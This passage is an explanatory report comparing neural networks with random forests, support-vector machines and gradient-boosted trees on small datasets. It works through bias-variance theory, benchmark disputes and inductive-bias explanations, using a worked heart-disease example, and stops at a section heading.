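# Why neural networks underperform classical classifiers on small datasets, and how the data-scarcity argument has been tested

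## The models compared, and what counts as a small dataset

Neural networks are the leading method for recognising images, speech and text. But when trained from scratch on a few dozen to a few thousand examples, they often predict new cases less accurately than methods that predate deep learning, such as the support-vector machine and the random forest. The usual explanation is that networks need more data. Judging that explanation requires knowing how the methods work, what people mean by "small", and how well established the gap is.

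Supervised classification starts from labeled examples, each a list of measurements, or features, paired with a class. A learning method takes these pairs and returns a rule g that assigns a class to any list of features. *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests* (Xu, Kinfu and colleagues, 2021) formally states the aim as making P[g(X) ≠ Y] small, where P[g(X) ≠ Y] is the probability that the rule gives a new case X a label other than its true label Y. Here, six invented patients are the training set and a seventh, G, is the new case.

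| Patient | Age | Blood pressure | Cholesterol | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 130 | 190 | no |
| B | 46 | 140 | 290 | yes |
| C | 52 | 150 | 210 | no |
| D | 57 | 135 | 240 | no |
| E | 62 | 145 | 230 | yes |
| F | 67 | 125 | 205 | yes |
| G | 55 | 145 | 255 | ? |

Training error is the share of patients A to F that a rule gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among patients who played no part in training, and only test error matters to a doctor. The rule "disease if the age is 46, 62 or 67, otherwise none" has no training error but is worthless for new patients. It overfits, meaning that it matches accidents of the training sample that don't carry over to new cases. However, a model that fits its training data perfectly can still predict well. In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk trained a random forest and a network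 on 400 simulated points with noisy labels until both fitted every point. The two still labelled 84% and 85% of new points correctly, close to the best the noise allowed.

Most methods also have settings that the researcher must choose, such as the size of a network. The sound way to choose them is by their score on a validation set, which is separate from both the training and the test data. Otherwise the choice can overfit too.

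### How each method reaches a prediction

In this report, "classical classifier" means a support-vector machine, a random forest or another method from before deep learning. Gradient-boosted trees are named separately because most recent comparisons use them and a result about boosted trees may not hold for random forests.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network of fully connected layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol by three weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if not. Units in the next layer do the same with the outputs of the first, and a final unit converts its sum into a probability of disease. The weights start out random. Training compares the predicted probabilities for A to F with the true labels, calculates how the error would change with each weight, adjusts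 every weight slightly to lower the error, and repeats this many times. For this table, an MLP with one hidden layer of ten units has 51 adjustable numbers to fit using only six patients. The architecture has no built-in assumptions about how the inputs are arranged, so cholesterol could just as well be the first column.

Unlike an MLP, a convolutional network (CNN) assumes that its inputs have a meaningful arrangement, because it applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image or signal. Sliding a filter across age, blood pressure and cholesterol would be pointless, since those columns have no natural order. On a patient's heart trace of 500 readings, a filter five readings wide multiplies five neighbouring values by five weights, adds the results and a constant, then moves along by one reading and repeats. A filter that responds to a sharp spike will therefore respond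 wherever the spike occurs. Later layers combine the filters' outputs into a probability, and training adjusts the weights just as in an MLP. Each filter needs only five weights and a constant for the whole trace, whereas a single MLP unit would need 500 weights, and an MLP would have to learn to detect the spike separately at each position.

A support-vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that separates the sick from the healthy by the widest margin. Often no straight boundary will do, and then a kernel measures how similar two patients are, for instance with a Gaussian function that falls from one towards zero as their measurements move apart. The prediction for G is the sign of

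f(G) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, G) + b,

where k is the kernel, xᵢ holds the measurements of training patient i, yᵢ is +1 for disease and −1 for none, and b is a constant. Training sets the weights αᵢ, and only patients on or inside the margin, or on the wrong side of the boundary, get a weight above zero. With every column on a common scale, G is most similar to E, who has the disease, and next to D, who does not, so the two pull the sum in opposite directions. The user has two main settings to choose: how fast similarity falls with distance, and how heavily to penalise training patients who end up on the wrong side.

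A random forest is built from decision trees, each of which cuts the table on one column at a time. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) explains that the standard method picks the cut at each step that scores best on a criterion such as Gini impurity. For two classes, a group's impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of sick patients in the group. Half of A to F are sick, so the impurity starts at 0.5. A cut at age 59.5 puts E and F, both sick, on one side and leaves one sick patient among four on the other, for an average impurity of 0.25. No other single cut gets below 0.4. A second cut, at a cholesterol of 265, separates B from A, C and D, and the tree now classifies all six patients correctly. It classifies G as healthy.

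Single trees are unstable, however. A random draw of six patients from the table, with repeats allowed, might miss D and include F twice. The same procedure would then cut at age 57 and at a cholesterol of 250, and would classify G as sick. A random forest makes use of this instability by growing hundreds of trees, each on its own random sample of the rows. Each tree tries only a random subset of the columns at every cut. The forest then averages the trees' votes, which partly cancels out their individual quirks.

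Gradient-boosted trees are decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The method first gives every patient in the table a score of 0.5, which is 0.5 too low for the sick and 0.5 too high for the healthy. A first tree with a single cut, again at age 59.5, raises E and F to 1 and lowers the other four to 0.25, their group's average. B is sick, so B's score is now 0.75 too low. The next tree therefore cuts at a cholesterol of 265, which raises B to 1 and lowers everyone else's score by 0.15. G ends with a score of 0.10, which means "no". Real implementations add only a fraction of each correction and continue for hundreds of trees. In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (2023), McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues name XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost as the three widely used versions.

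### What counts as small

Researchers have no agreed threshold for a small dataset. Olson and colleagues took theirs from the UCI repository, a public collection long used to compare machine-learning methods. The median dataset in their selection has 601 training cases; a quarter have 208 or fewer, and the largest has 67,557. McElfresh and colleagues capped their group of smallest datasets at 1,250 rows. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, used "small" for datasets of up to 10,000 rows, the range of their model TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, called 10,000 rows "medium-sized" and excluded datasets with fewer than 3,000. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*,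 described their public leaderboard for tabular methods as covering the small to medium regime, which they defined as 500 to 250,000 training rows.

Two papers can disagree about "small data" without using any datasets of the same size. What counts as small also changes as the technology improves. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from the model's developer, Prior Labs, lists the number of rows up to which successive versions performed best: 1,000, then 10,000, then 100,000, then a million. Prior Labs' earlier report, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), gave 50,000 rather than 100,000 for the third version. The supply of data does not change as much. When Hollmann and colleagues wrote, 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a popular site for sharing tables, had fewer than 10,000 rows.

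Medical studies often fall far below any of these limits. *Artificial intelligence in lung cancer diagnostic imaging*, a review of research from 2018 and 2019, found a median of 179 patients and a range of 7 to 62,019 among the 59 studies that gave a number. In radiomics, which turns medical scans into columns of numbers, *Are deep models in radiomics performing better than generic models?* reports a median training group of 196. Studies of wearable motion sensors had medians ranging from 24 participants in general and preventive medicine to 103 in otolaryngology, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Inertial Measurement Units in Medicine*. Of the 30 brain-signal studies in *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness*, 16 had fewer than 50 patients.

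Dataset size also depends on what a study counts. The lung-cancer studies that counted nodules instead of patients had a median of 1,152 nodules, but nodules from the same patient are not independent evidence in the way that different patients are.

At these sizes, both the model and the measurement of its accuracy become unreliable. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, reviewed studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people and found that smaller samples went with higher reported accuracy. Less data should not make prediction easier, so they suspected that the validation methods were failing to detect overfitting. Their simulations showed that one common form of cross-validation gives strongly biased estimates. The same problem could affect a comparison of a neural network with a random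 forest on 80 patients.

### The gap to be explained

*Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues, 2014) made random forests the standard to beat, just as deep learning was taking over image recognition. The study ran 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 datasets, nearly all from the UCI repository. The datasets ranged from 10 to 130,064 examples. One contains 303 heart-disease records from Cleveland, a real counterpart of the table above. The study left out 25 large-scale datasets that its software could not handle.

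For most datasets, they split the examples into two halves, trained each classifier on one half under various settings, and kept the settings that scored best on the other half. They then ran a four-fold test on the whole dataset with those settings, each time training on part of the data and testing on the rest. They compared classifiers by their average rank across the datasets, where lower is better.

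Two versions of the random forest ranked first and second, with average ranks of 32.9 and 33.1, and an SVM with a Gaussian kernel ranked third with 36.8. The top forest won outright on only 12 of the 121 datasets, but on 102 of them it reached more than 90% of the best accuracy any classifier achieved. The best classifier built from ordinary MLPs, a committee of five networks with fewer than ten hidden units each, ranked tenth with 44.1.

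Those networks were tiny by later standards. The MLPs mostly had thirty hidden units or fewer, and none of the networks was deep, so the study provides little evidence about large networks. Two results also conflict with the idea that networks simply do worse when data are scarce. On the 55 datasets with only two classes, the committee of MLPs had the best rank of any classifier, 36.2 against 44.2 for the top forest. And when Fernández-Delgado and colleagues gave larger datasets more weight, no network made the top twenty, the opposite of what one would expect if networks lacked only data. Perhaps an MLP with thirty hidden units has too little capacity to benefit from thousands of extra rows.

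Two years later Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016), in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, disputed both the method and the conclusion. They mainly objected that the study had no held-out test set. The study used half of the data to choose each classifier's settings, then returned that half to the pool for the final test. About half the test examples had therefore already helped to choose the settings, which inflates the scores of any classifier with settings to tune. The four test sets also overlapped. In the smallest dataset, which had ten examples, two appeared three times each in the test sets and six never appeared.

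Failed runs were another problem. When a classifier crashed on a dataset, the study left that dataset out of the classifier's average, so different classifiers had effectively sat different exams. Wainberg and colleagues recomputed the averages of the eight most accurate classifiers on the datasets that all eight had completed:

| Classifier | Average rank | Accuracy as first reported (%) | Accuracy on shared datasets (%) |
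|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, tuned, parallel version | 32.9 | 81.96 | 81.32 |
| Random forest, tuned | 33.1 | 82.30 | 81.78 |
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 36.8 | 81.81 | 81.30 |
| SVM, polynomial kernel | 38.0 | 81.19 | 81.06 |
| Random forest, untuned | 39.4 | 81.93 | 81.58 |
| Extreme learning machine, Gaussian kernel | 39.6 | 81.96 | 81.84 |
| Committee of five small MLPs | 44.1 | 79.4 | not recomputed |

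On the shared datasets, the top-ranked forest is level with the Gaussian SVM, while the other two forests remain 0.48 and 0.28 points ahead of the SVM. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had argued that the top forest beat the SVM by larger margins than it lost by, but the totals they gave belonged to the other tuned forest. Using the correct figures, Wainberg and colleagues calculated that the top forest's advantage is 0.007 percentage points per dataset. They also noted that the three best forests are one program run with different wrappers and settings, so "three of the top five" overstates the case. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had already found no significant difference between the top forest and the leading SVMs, and Wainberg and colleagues found none between the other tuned forest and the Gaussian SVM (p = 0.8).

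It is less clear how much this helps the neural networks. The network at the top of the recomputed list is the extreme learning machine, which in its usual form leaves the hidden weights random and fits only the output layer. The version here replaces the hidden layer with a Gaussian kernel, which makes it more like an SVM than an MLP. The committee of real MLPs stayed behind the top forest when Wainberg and colleagues redid the significance test with a more suitable method (p = 0.02). With nine comparisons, that is weak evidence of a difference, but it is not evidence of a tie. The tuning error cannot explain the forest's strong result either, because the untuned forest could not benefit from it and still reached 81.58%. Wainberg and colleagues did not rerun the classifiers with a clean test set, so nobody knows how much the error inflated the other scores.

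The remaining gap is modest, with forests and SVMs roughly level and ordinary MLPs two or three points of accuracy behind. McElfresh and colleagues later found something similar on their 57 smallest datasets, where the random forest had an average rank of 7.65 among 19 methods, the SVM 9.54, and two plain MLPs 9.77 and 11.49. A ResNet, a network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers, did better than either classical classifier, at 6.75, so not all networks share the deficit.

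The random forest, once the top performer, has since become a baseline. TabArena's rating scale gives a default forest 1,000 points, and a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss. By November 2026, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) had reported a rating of 1,904 for its own pretrained table model and higher ratings for two rivals. However, those models were pretrained on many other tables, and the older gap concerns networks trained from scratch.

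Researchers have offered four explanations for that gap. The data-scarcity argument is that a few hundred examples are too few to reliably fit a model as flexible as a neural network. Grinsztajn and colleagues instead point to inductive bias, the assumptions a method brings to the data before training, and argue that neural networks' assumptions suit tables badly. Olson and colleagues' results support the view that the gap is small and comes largely from how people train networks. The work on TabPFN suggests that networks trained from scratch lack prior knowledge of what datasets tend to look like, which pretraining can supply.

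## First view: too few examples for so flexible a model

A vast range of values for the small MLP's 51 parameters would reproduce the labels of patients A to F in the heart table, but the resulting rules would disagree about G. According to the data-scarcity argument, the network's answer for G then depends on which six patients happened to be in the sample and which random weights training started from. With six thousand patients, the rules that still fit would mostly agree. Biau, Scornet and Welbl (2016) write in *Neural Random Forests* that a network's many parameters make it expressive but raise the risk of overfitting, "especially on small data sets".

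People often present the argument as a chart in which classical methods start slightly ahead and level off, while deep learning starts behind and keeps improving. Kocaman's doctoral thesis, *Learning from small samples* (2024), reprints one such chart and describes it as a "qualitative estimation". The curves are a sketch that illustrates the argument but doesn't support it; the support comes from statistics.

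### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine that a hundred hospitals each train the same kind of model on 200 patients from the same population, and each predicts G's probability of heart disease. Suppose the true probability is 0.7. The hospitals' predictions average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the truth, in this case −0.1. Variance measures the scatter, 0.2² = 0.04. Noise is the error that would remain even for a hospital that knew the true probability, because G either has the disease or doesn't: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, set out the standard result that these parts add up:

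E[(y − h(x))²] = noise + (E[h(x)] − f(x))² + E[(h(x) − E[h(x)])²]

For a patient with measurements x, y is the outcome (1 or 0), f(x) is the true probability that y = 1, and h(x) is the model's prediction. The second term is the squared bias and the third is the variance. For G the sum is 0.21 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.26.

Variance depends heavily on the number of examples. In a linear regression with p weights, the variance of the predictions averages σ²p/n over the training patients, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of patients. With four weights and 200 patients, this is 0.02σ². With 51 weights it rises to about 0.26σ², and reducing it to 0.02σ² again takes roughly 2,550 patients. Extra patients reduce bias much less, since a straight line can't match a curve however many points it is fitted to. A flexible model has little bias, so on a small sample most of its avoidable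 error is variance.

Kösters, Schöne and Kohlhase argue in *Benchmarking of Machine Learning Models for Tabular Scarce Data* that people with scarce data should use simple models, because variance rises with model complexity and matters most when data is scarce. They cite earlier experiments on seven datasets, with training sets from 32 to more than 30,000 examples, in which variance made up its largest share of the error on the smallest sets. But those experiments used decision trees, and Kösters and colleagues left neural networks out of their own benchmark, so they applied the data-scarcity argument without testing it.

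The decomposition also applies only loosely to classification. If the true probability is 0.7, the right label for G is "sick", and any prediction above 0.5 produces it. Hospitals whose predictions range from 0.55 to 0.85 all give the same label, so their variance causes no errors. If the predictions average 0.45, more variance even helps, because some predictions then rise above 0.5 by chance. Neal and colleagues show that the classification error is at most four times the squared error. A low squared error therefore guarantees few wrong labels, though there may also be few when the squared error is high.

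### How the rivals hold variance down

A support-vector machine chooses its boundary by minimising

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ,

where w holds the weights that define the boundary, ξᵢ is how far training patient i falls short of the margin, and C sets the penalty for falling short. The margin is 2/‖w‖ wide, so small weights mean a wide margin. Many boundaries may separate the same patients, but this rule singles out one of them. The function is also convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys in which a search could get stuck. Two runs on the same patients therefore reach the same boundary, wherever they start. Nor does the boundary move if a patient well clear of the margin drops out of the sample.

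A classifier with low variance can have high bias. Kösters and colleagues ran an SVM with default settings on a dataset of 178 wines and got an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of about 0.6. Decision trees and logistic regression reached about 0.95. The SVM scored just as badly on the wines it had trained on, so it was underfitting, and they suggested that adjusting the kernel might have helped.

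Random forests reduce variance by averaging. Suppose each of B trees makes a prediction for G with variance s², and any two trees' predictions have correlation r. The variance of the sum contains B terms of s², one per tree, and B(B − 1) terms of r·s², one for each ordered pair of different trees. Dividing the sum by B to get the average divides its variance by B²:

(1/B²) × [B·s² + B(B − 1)·r·s²] = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/B

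With s² = 1, r = 0.3 and B = 500, the variance is 0.3 + 0.7/500 = 0.301, less than a third of a single tree's. Ten trees are enough to reduce it to 0.37, but no number of trees can reduce it below 0.3. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) derives an exact version of this identity for a fixed set of patients and attributes the limit to the trees reusing the same patients and tending to split the data in similar places.

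Once a forest has a few hundred trees, the only way to reduce its variance much further is to make the trees less alike. Trying a random subset of the columns at each cut does this. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook chapter *Random Forests* gives 0.05 or lower as a typical correlation between trees, which would put the variance of 500 trees at about 0.05. The individual trees may get worse, because some of the best cuts are unavailable. Averaging does not correct this, since a forest has the same bias as each of its trees, as Louppe (2014) shows in *Understanding Random Forests*. In the simulations of *When do Random Forests work?* (2025), the randomness always lowered the forest's variance, so whether it helps depends on how much bias it adds.

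Variance may not fully explain even how well forests perform. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) point out in *Why do Random Forests Work?* that an average of trees can represent functions that no single tree can. In their experiments, this was an important part of the forest's advantage on inputs unlike the training data.

Training one network from one random start involves none of this averaging. Neal and colleagues split a network's variance into two parts, one from the training sample and one from the randomness of training, chiefly the starting weights. An SVM has only the first part. The forest formula has both, since r·s² comes from the sample and (1 − r)·s² comes from the random growing of trees. The second part shrinks as B rises. A single network is the case B = 1, so it keeps both parts in full. The derivation isn't specific to trees, however. If two networks trained on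 the same patients from different starts also had a correlation of 0.3, averaging 500 of them would cut the variance by the same 70%. The committee of five MLPs in Fernández-Delgado and colleagues' comparison was a small version of this.

### Choosing settings with thirty patients

Small datasets have a second cost, which falls on the choice of settings. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients and holds out 15% of them for validation. That leaves 30 patients on whom to compare one network with another. If a network is truly 80% accurate, its score on 30 patients has a standard error of

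√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073,

or about 7 percentage points. Scores anywhere from 66% to 94% would be unremarkable. A single patient shifts the score by 3.3 points, which is more than the whole gap between forests and ordinary MLPs in many comparisons.

A network has many settings, including the number of layers, the units in each layer, the size of each training step, the length of training, and the strength of any penalty on large weights. Three options for each of these five make 243 combinations. Suppose the hospital tries only twenty, and all twenty resulting networks are truly 80% accurate. If their mistakes were independent, the best of them would probably label at least 28 of the 30 patients correctly (93%). In practice, different networks tend to fail on the same patients, which reduces the exaggeration, but luck would still determine which network scored highest.

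Training settings also seem to matter more when data are scarce. When Neal and colleagues cut their training set to 100 images of handwritten digits, their results became more sensitive to step size, and they had to tune it separately for each size of network.

Forests largely avoid the problem. Breiman introduced the method in *Random Forests* and found that results hardly depended on how many columns each cut could choose from. Hastie and colleagues report that forests do well with very little tuning. They also describe a way to check a forest without holding out any patients. Each tree's random draw misses about 37% of the patients, so in a forest of 500 trees, about 180 were trained without a given patient, and their combined vote is a fair test on that patient. All 200 patients are then used for both training and checking, which cuts the standard error to under 3 points.

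Cross-validation offers networks something similar, since every patient takes a turn in the test group. But the researcher has to retrain the network for every turn and every combination of settings, and the best of many scores still overstates how well the chosen network performs. An SVM also needs tuning, as the wine result suggests, but it has only two main settings.

### Networks that memorise and still predict

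The weakest step in the data-scarcity argument is the inference that a model that can fit anything will predict badly. Older learning theory seemed to justify this inference with capacity bounds, which limit how far test error can exceed training error. The limit rises with the model's capacity and falls as the number of examples grows. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a model can label in every possible way. Another is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the model can fit random labels on average.

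Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this reasoning on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They trained several networks on the real labels, then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again. These are their results without any technique meant to prevent overfitting:

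| Network | Adjustable numbers | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, real labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (a CNN) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| AlexNet (a CNN) | 1,387,786 | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| MLP, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
| MLP, one layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

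All four networks could memorise random labels almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images was then 10%, the same as guessing. When the labels were real, all four predicted far better than chance. A network that fits random labels perfectly has the highest possible Rademacher complexity, so the bound guarantees only that its test error is at most 100%. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to test accuracy, since the larger MLP has the most parameters in the table but scores 33 points below Inception.

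The experiment used fifty thousand images, so it does not show that networks have low variance on 200 patients, but it does show that a high parameter count is not proof of high variance. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples with d features. For 200 patients with three measurements each, 403 parameters are enough. By that standard, almost any practical network is "too flexible" for a small dataset, even if it predicts well. The network in Olson and colleagues' simulation, for example, predicted well despite fitting all 400 of its noisy training points.

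The classical rivals are no less flexible. If no two patients have identical measurements, an SVM with a narrow enough Gaussian kernel can fit any labelling of them, and so can a fully grown tree. Another example is the Gaussian process, a kernel method that predicts with probabilities. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes it as typically more flexible than any standard network, yet often strongest, relative to other methods, on small datasets. However, Kösters and colleagues' Gaussian processes badly overfitted several of the small datasets, apparently because the assumed noise level was wrong. So a very flexible method can do well with little data, but only if something keeps it from overfitting.

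Neal and colleagues measured variance directly by resampling their training set of 100 handwritten digits fifty times and training a network on each version, at several network widths. The wider networks' predictions varied less from one network to the next, and their bias was lower too, whereas the data-scarcity argument implies that variance should rise with size. On larger image datasets, the part of the variance due to the random starting weights shrank with width, while the part due to the sample rose slowly and then levelled off. In the limit of infinite width, variance can be lower still. The result held for width but not for depth, and the experiment included no forest or SVM, so it doesn't show whether the wide networks' variance was low enough to compete.

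In a related finding, called double descent, test error first falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as overfitting sets in. It peaks near the point where the model can just fit every training example, then falls again. At the peak, few solutions fit every example, and those that do are contorted. With more parameters, many solutions fit, and training tends to settle on a simple one. *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (2021) likewise proposes, as a working hypothesis, that training itself favours some perfect fits over others.

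It is doubtful that double descent matters much in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it is no longer expected under ordinary practices such as stopping training early, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language and vision models improve with size. Double descent is useful mainly as a counterexample to the data-scarcity argument, because it shows that adding parameters can reduce overfitting.

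### Effective complexity

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) proposes an effective number of parameters to replace the raw count. The measure uses the fact that many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. If patient i's label gets weight wᵢ in the prediction for G, and the labels carry independent noise of variance σ², then the noise adds σ² Σ wᵢ² to the variance of the prediction. The effective number of parameters is n times the average of Σ wᵢ² over the patients of interest. The average variance due to noise is then σ² times the effective number, divided by n, which is the linear-regression formula with effective parameters in place of p. This formula is exact only when the weights do not depend on the labels, and in trees and networks they do.

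A tree grown on 200 patients until each has their own leaf predicts for G by copying one patient's label, so one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. If it does this for everyone, it has 200 effective parameters. Averaging five such trees that each pick a different patient gives five weights of 0.2, so Σ wᵢ² = 0.2, or 40 effective parameters. The average has five times as many leaves as the single tree but a fifth as many effective parameters. This helps explain an earlier demonstration of double descent in trees, in which researchers enlarged a single tree as far as it would go and then added more trees. Curth and colleagues found that the second descent began exactly where the researchers switched from enlarging the tree to adding more, and that switching earlier moved the peak. When they plotted the curve against effective parameters, it took the familiar U shape.

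Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the effective number of parameters to neural networks by treating each small training step as approximately linear. They trained networks of increasing width to tell cats from dogs. The effective number kept rising with width on the training images, but on new images it fell once the networks were wide enough to fit all the training examples.

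Their analysis also suggests one way networks could really be more erratic. When a tree predicts, its weights on the training patients lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, however unusual the new patient is. The corresponding weights in a network's training steps have no such limit, so they can become extreme for a patient unlike any in the training set. When Jeffares and colleagues added a growing number of unusual houses to the test set of a housing dataset, the network's error grew faster than that of gradient-boosted trees. They did not test random forests, although a forest that averages its trees' predictions has the same limits on its weights as a single tree.

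Researchers have not agreed on how to measure effective complexity. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that the measure used by Curth and colleagues is close to a restatement of test error, which would make its agreement with test error unsurprising. Their alternative is based on how similar the model's internal representations of different inputs are. Each input has a vector φ(x) of internal features, and the complexity is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between two such vectors. It ranges from 0, when all the vectors are identical and the model can only predict a constant, to 1, when they are all orthogonal and the model can fit each input separately.

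As a forest gains trees, Allerbo and Schön's measure rises because it captures what a model could express, while the older measure from Curth and colleagues falls because it captures how heavily a trained model depends on individual labels. The older measure is more relevant to the data-scarcity argument.

Wilson approaches the question through a different kind of bound. Before seeing any data, give every possible rule h a prior probability P(h), with simpler rules getting more. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

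test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where "test error" means the error rate over all future cases. A rule that takes k bits to write down can have a prior of 2⁻ᵏ. Writing the 51 numbers of the small MLP at 32 bits each takes 1,632 bits. With 200 patients and δ = 0.05, the added term is 1.68, and since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is useless. With 20,000 patients the term falls to 0.17. But if training on the original 200 patients had produced a rule that needed only 20 bits, the term would be 0.21. A much simpler solution can therefore do nearly as much for the guarantee as a hundred times the data, even when the model that produced it could have expressed far more complicated ones.

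Wilson illustrates the point by fitting simulated data with a second-degree polynomial, a fifteenth-degree polynomial, and a fifteenth-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term. The penalised version matched or beat the others at every sample size. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) gives a bound that doesn't depend on the model, but the paper concerns very large models trained on very large datasets, so it offers little help with 200 patients.

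The surviving version of the data-scarcity argument concerns variance and effective complexity. On a few hundred examples, a network trained once from scratch may depend more on individual labels and on its random initialization than a forest or an SVM does, and a validation set of thirty examples is too small to find the settings that would reduce this dependence. Recent theory makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. O'Connell's identity covers only forests, Wilson's bound limits a network's error but doesn't compare it with a forest's, and Allerbo and Schön measure flexibility, not variance. If this version is right, the gap should narrow when researchers average many networks or push training towards simpler solutions, and learning-curve experiments should show it closing as examples are added.

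## Second view: networks make the wrong assumptions about tables

A rival view is that neural networks underperform because of their inductive bias, the assumptions built into a method, rather than a shortage of examples. A decision tree, for instance, splits the data on one column at a time, so it predicts heart disease well if the disease follows rules like "age above 59.5", and badly if it depends on a blend of age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Grinsztajn and colleagues argue that the biases of trees suit tables and those of neural networks don't. They tested this by altering tables in ways that should favour one kind of model over the other.

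### The benchmark

They first had to show that there was a gap to explain, so they collected 45 tables whose columns measure different kinds of things, which excluded images and signals. They also left out time series, games such as poker and chess (where the inputs fully determine the label), and tables so easy that a simple model nearly matched a strong one. They capped training sets at 10,000 rows, dropped missing values and reduced every classification task to two equally common classes.

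The tree-based models were random forests, XGBoost and a second version of gradient-boosted trees. The neural networks were an MLP, a ResNet and two transformers, which learn how much each input should influence the processing of the others. Each model was run with about 400 random combinations of settings on each dataset. The tree-based models performed better whether the search had tried one combination or hundreds. The gap was narrower on tables with only numerical columns, but most of it remained, so categories such as "smoker" or "non-smoker" explain only some of it.

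Only one dataset, a wine dataset with 2,554 rows, fell below the study's 3,000-row minimum. Because 70% of the rows went to training, even this dataset had roughly 1,800 training examples, three times the median in Olson and colleagues' selection. Grinsztajn and colleagues list small datasets among the questions for future work, so their explanation of why trees win on several thousand rows may not apply to datasets with a few hundred. Their benchmark also didn't include an SVM.

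### A bias towards smooth functions

In the first of three interventions, all on numerical classification tasks, Grinsztajn and colleagues blurred the training labels. They replaced each label with a weighted average of the labels around it,

Ỹ(xᵢ) = Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) yⱼ / Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where K is a Gaussian that falls from 1 towards 0 as two rows move apart. Suppose patient B, who is sick, counts with weight 1, the healthy patients A and C count with weight 0.5 each, and everyone else is too far away to matter. B's label then drops from 1 to 0.5. A wider Gaussian wipes out more of the fine detail. The test labels stayed as they were.

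A little smoothing markedly lowered the accuracy of the trees but hardly affected the networks. If the fine detail had been noise, removing it would not have hurt predictions on unsmoothed test labels, so the detail was real and the networks had made little use of it. However, Grinsztajn and colleagues kept only the five most important columns of each table for this test, because this kind of smoothing works poorly with many columns.

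Grinsztajn and colleagues also give an example from an electricity dataset. Trained on its two most important columns with default settings, a random forest reached 85% test accuracy and an MLP 80%. The forest learned irregular patterns along the date column that the MLP missed. They report that it was hard, though not impossible, to find settings that let an MLP learn such patterns.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, had already shown where this bias comes from. They trained a six-layer network on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. A rapidly oscillating function has steep slopes, which require large weights, and training increases the weights only gradually. The high-frequency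 waves were also the first to disappear when the researchers randomly perturbed the trained weights, which suggests that relatively few settings of the weights can produce them.

The same bias can protect a network from noise. Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the labels of handwritten digits. A low-frequency wave damaged the predictions, but a high-frequency one did little harm if training stopped at the right moment, because the network learned the digits before it learned the wave. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found a bias towards low frequencies in modern image classifiers too. Changes that raised their accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

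Whether assuming smoothness helps therefore depends on the data. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) argues that this assumption is hard to defend for tables, because the columns differ in meaning, scale and distribution, so there is no natural measure of how close two rows are. Sample size also matters. A forest can learn a jagged pattern along a date column from 10,000 rows, but with 200 rows hardly any method could tell such a pattern from chance, and a bias towards smooth functions might do little harm or even help.

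### Useless columns and rotated tables

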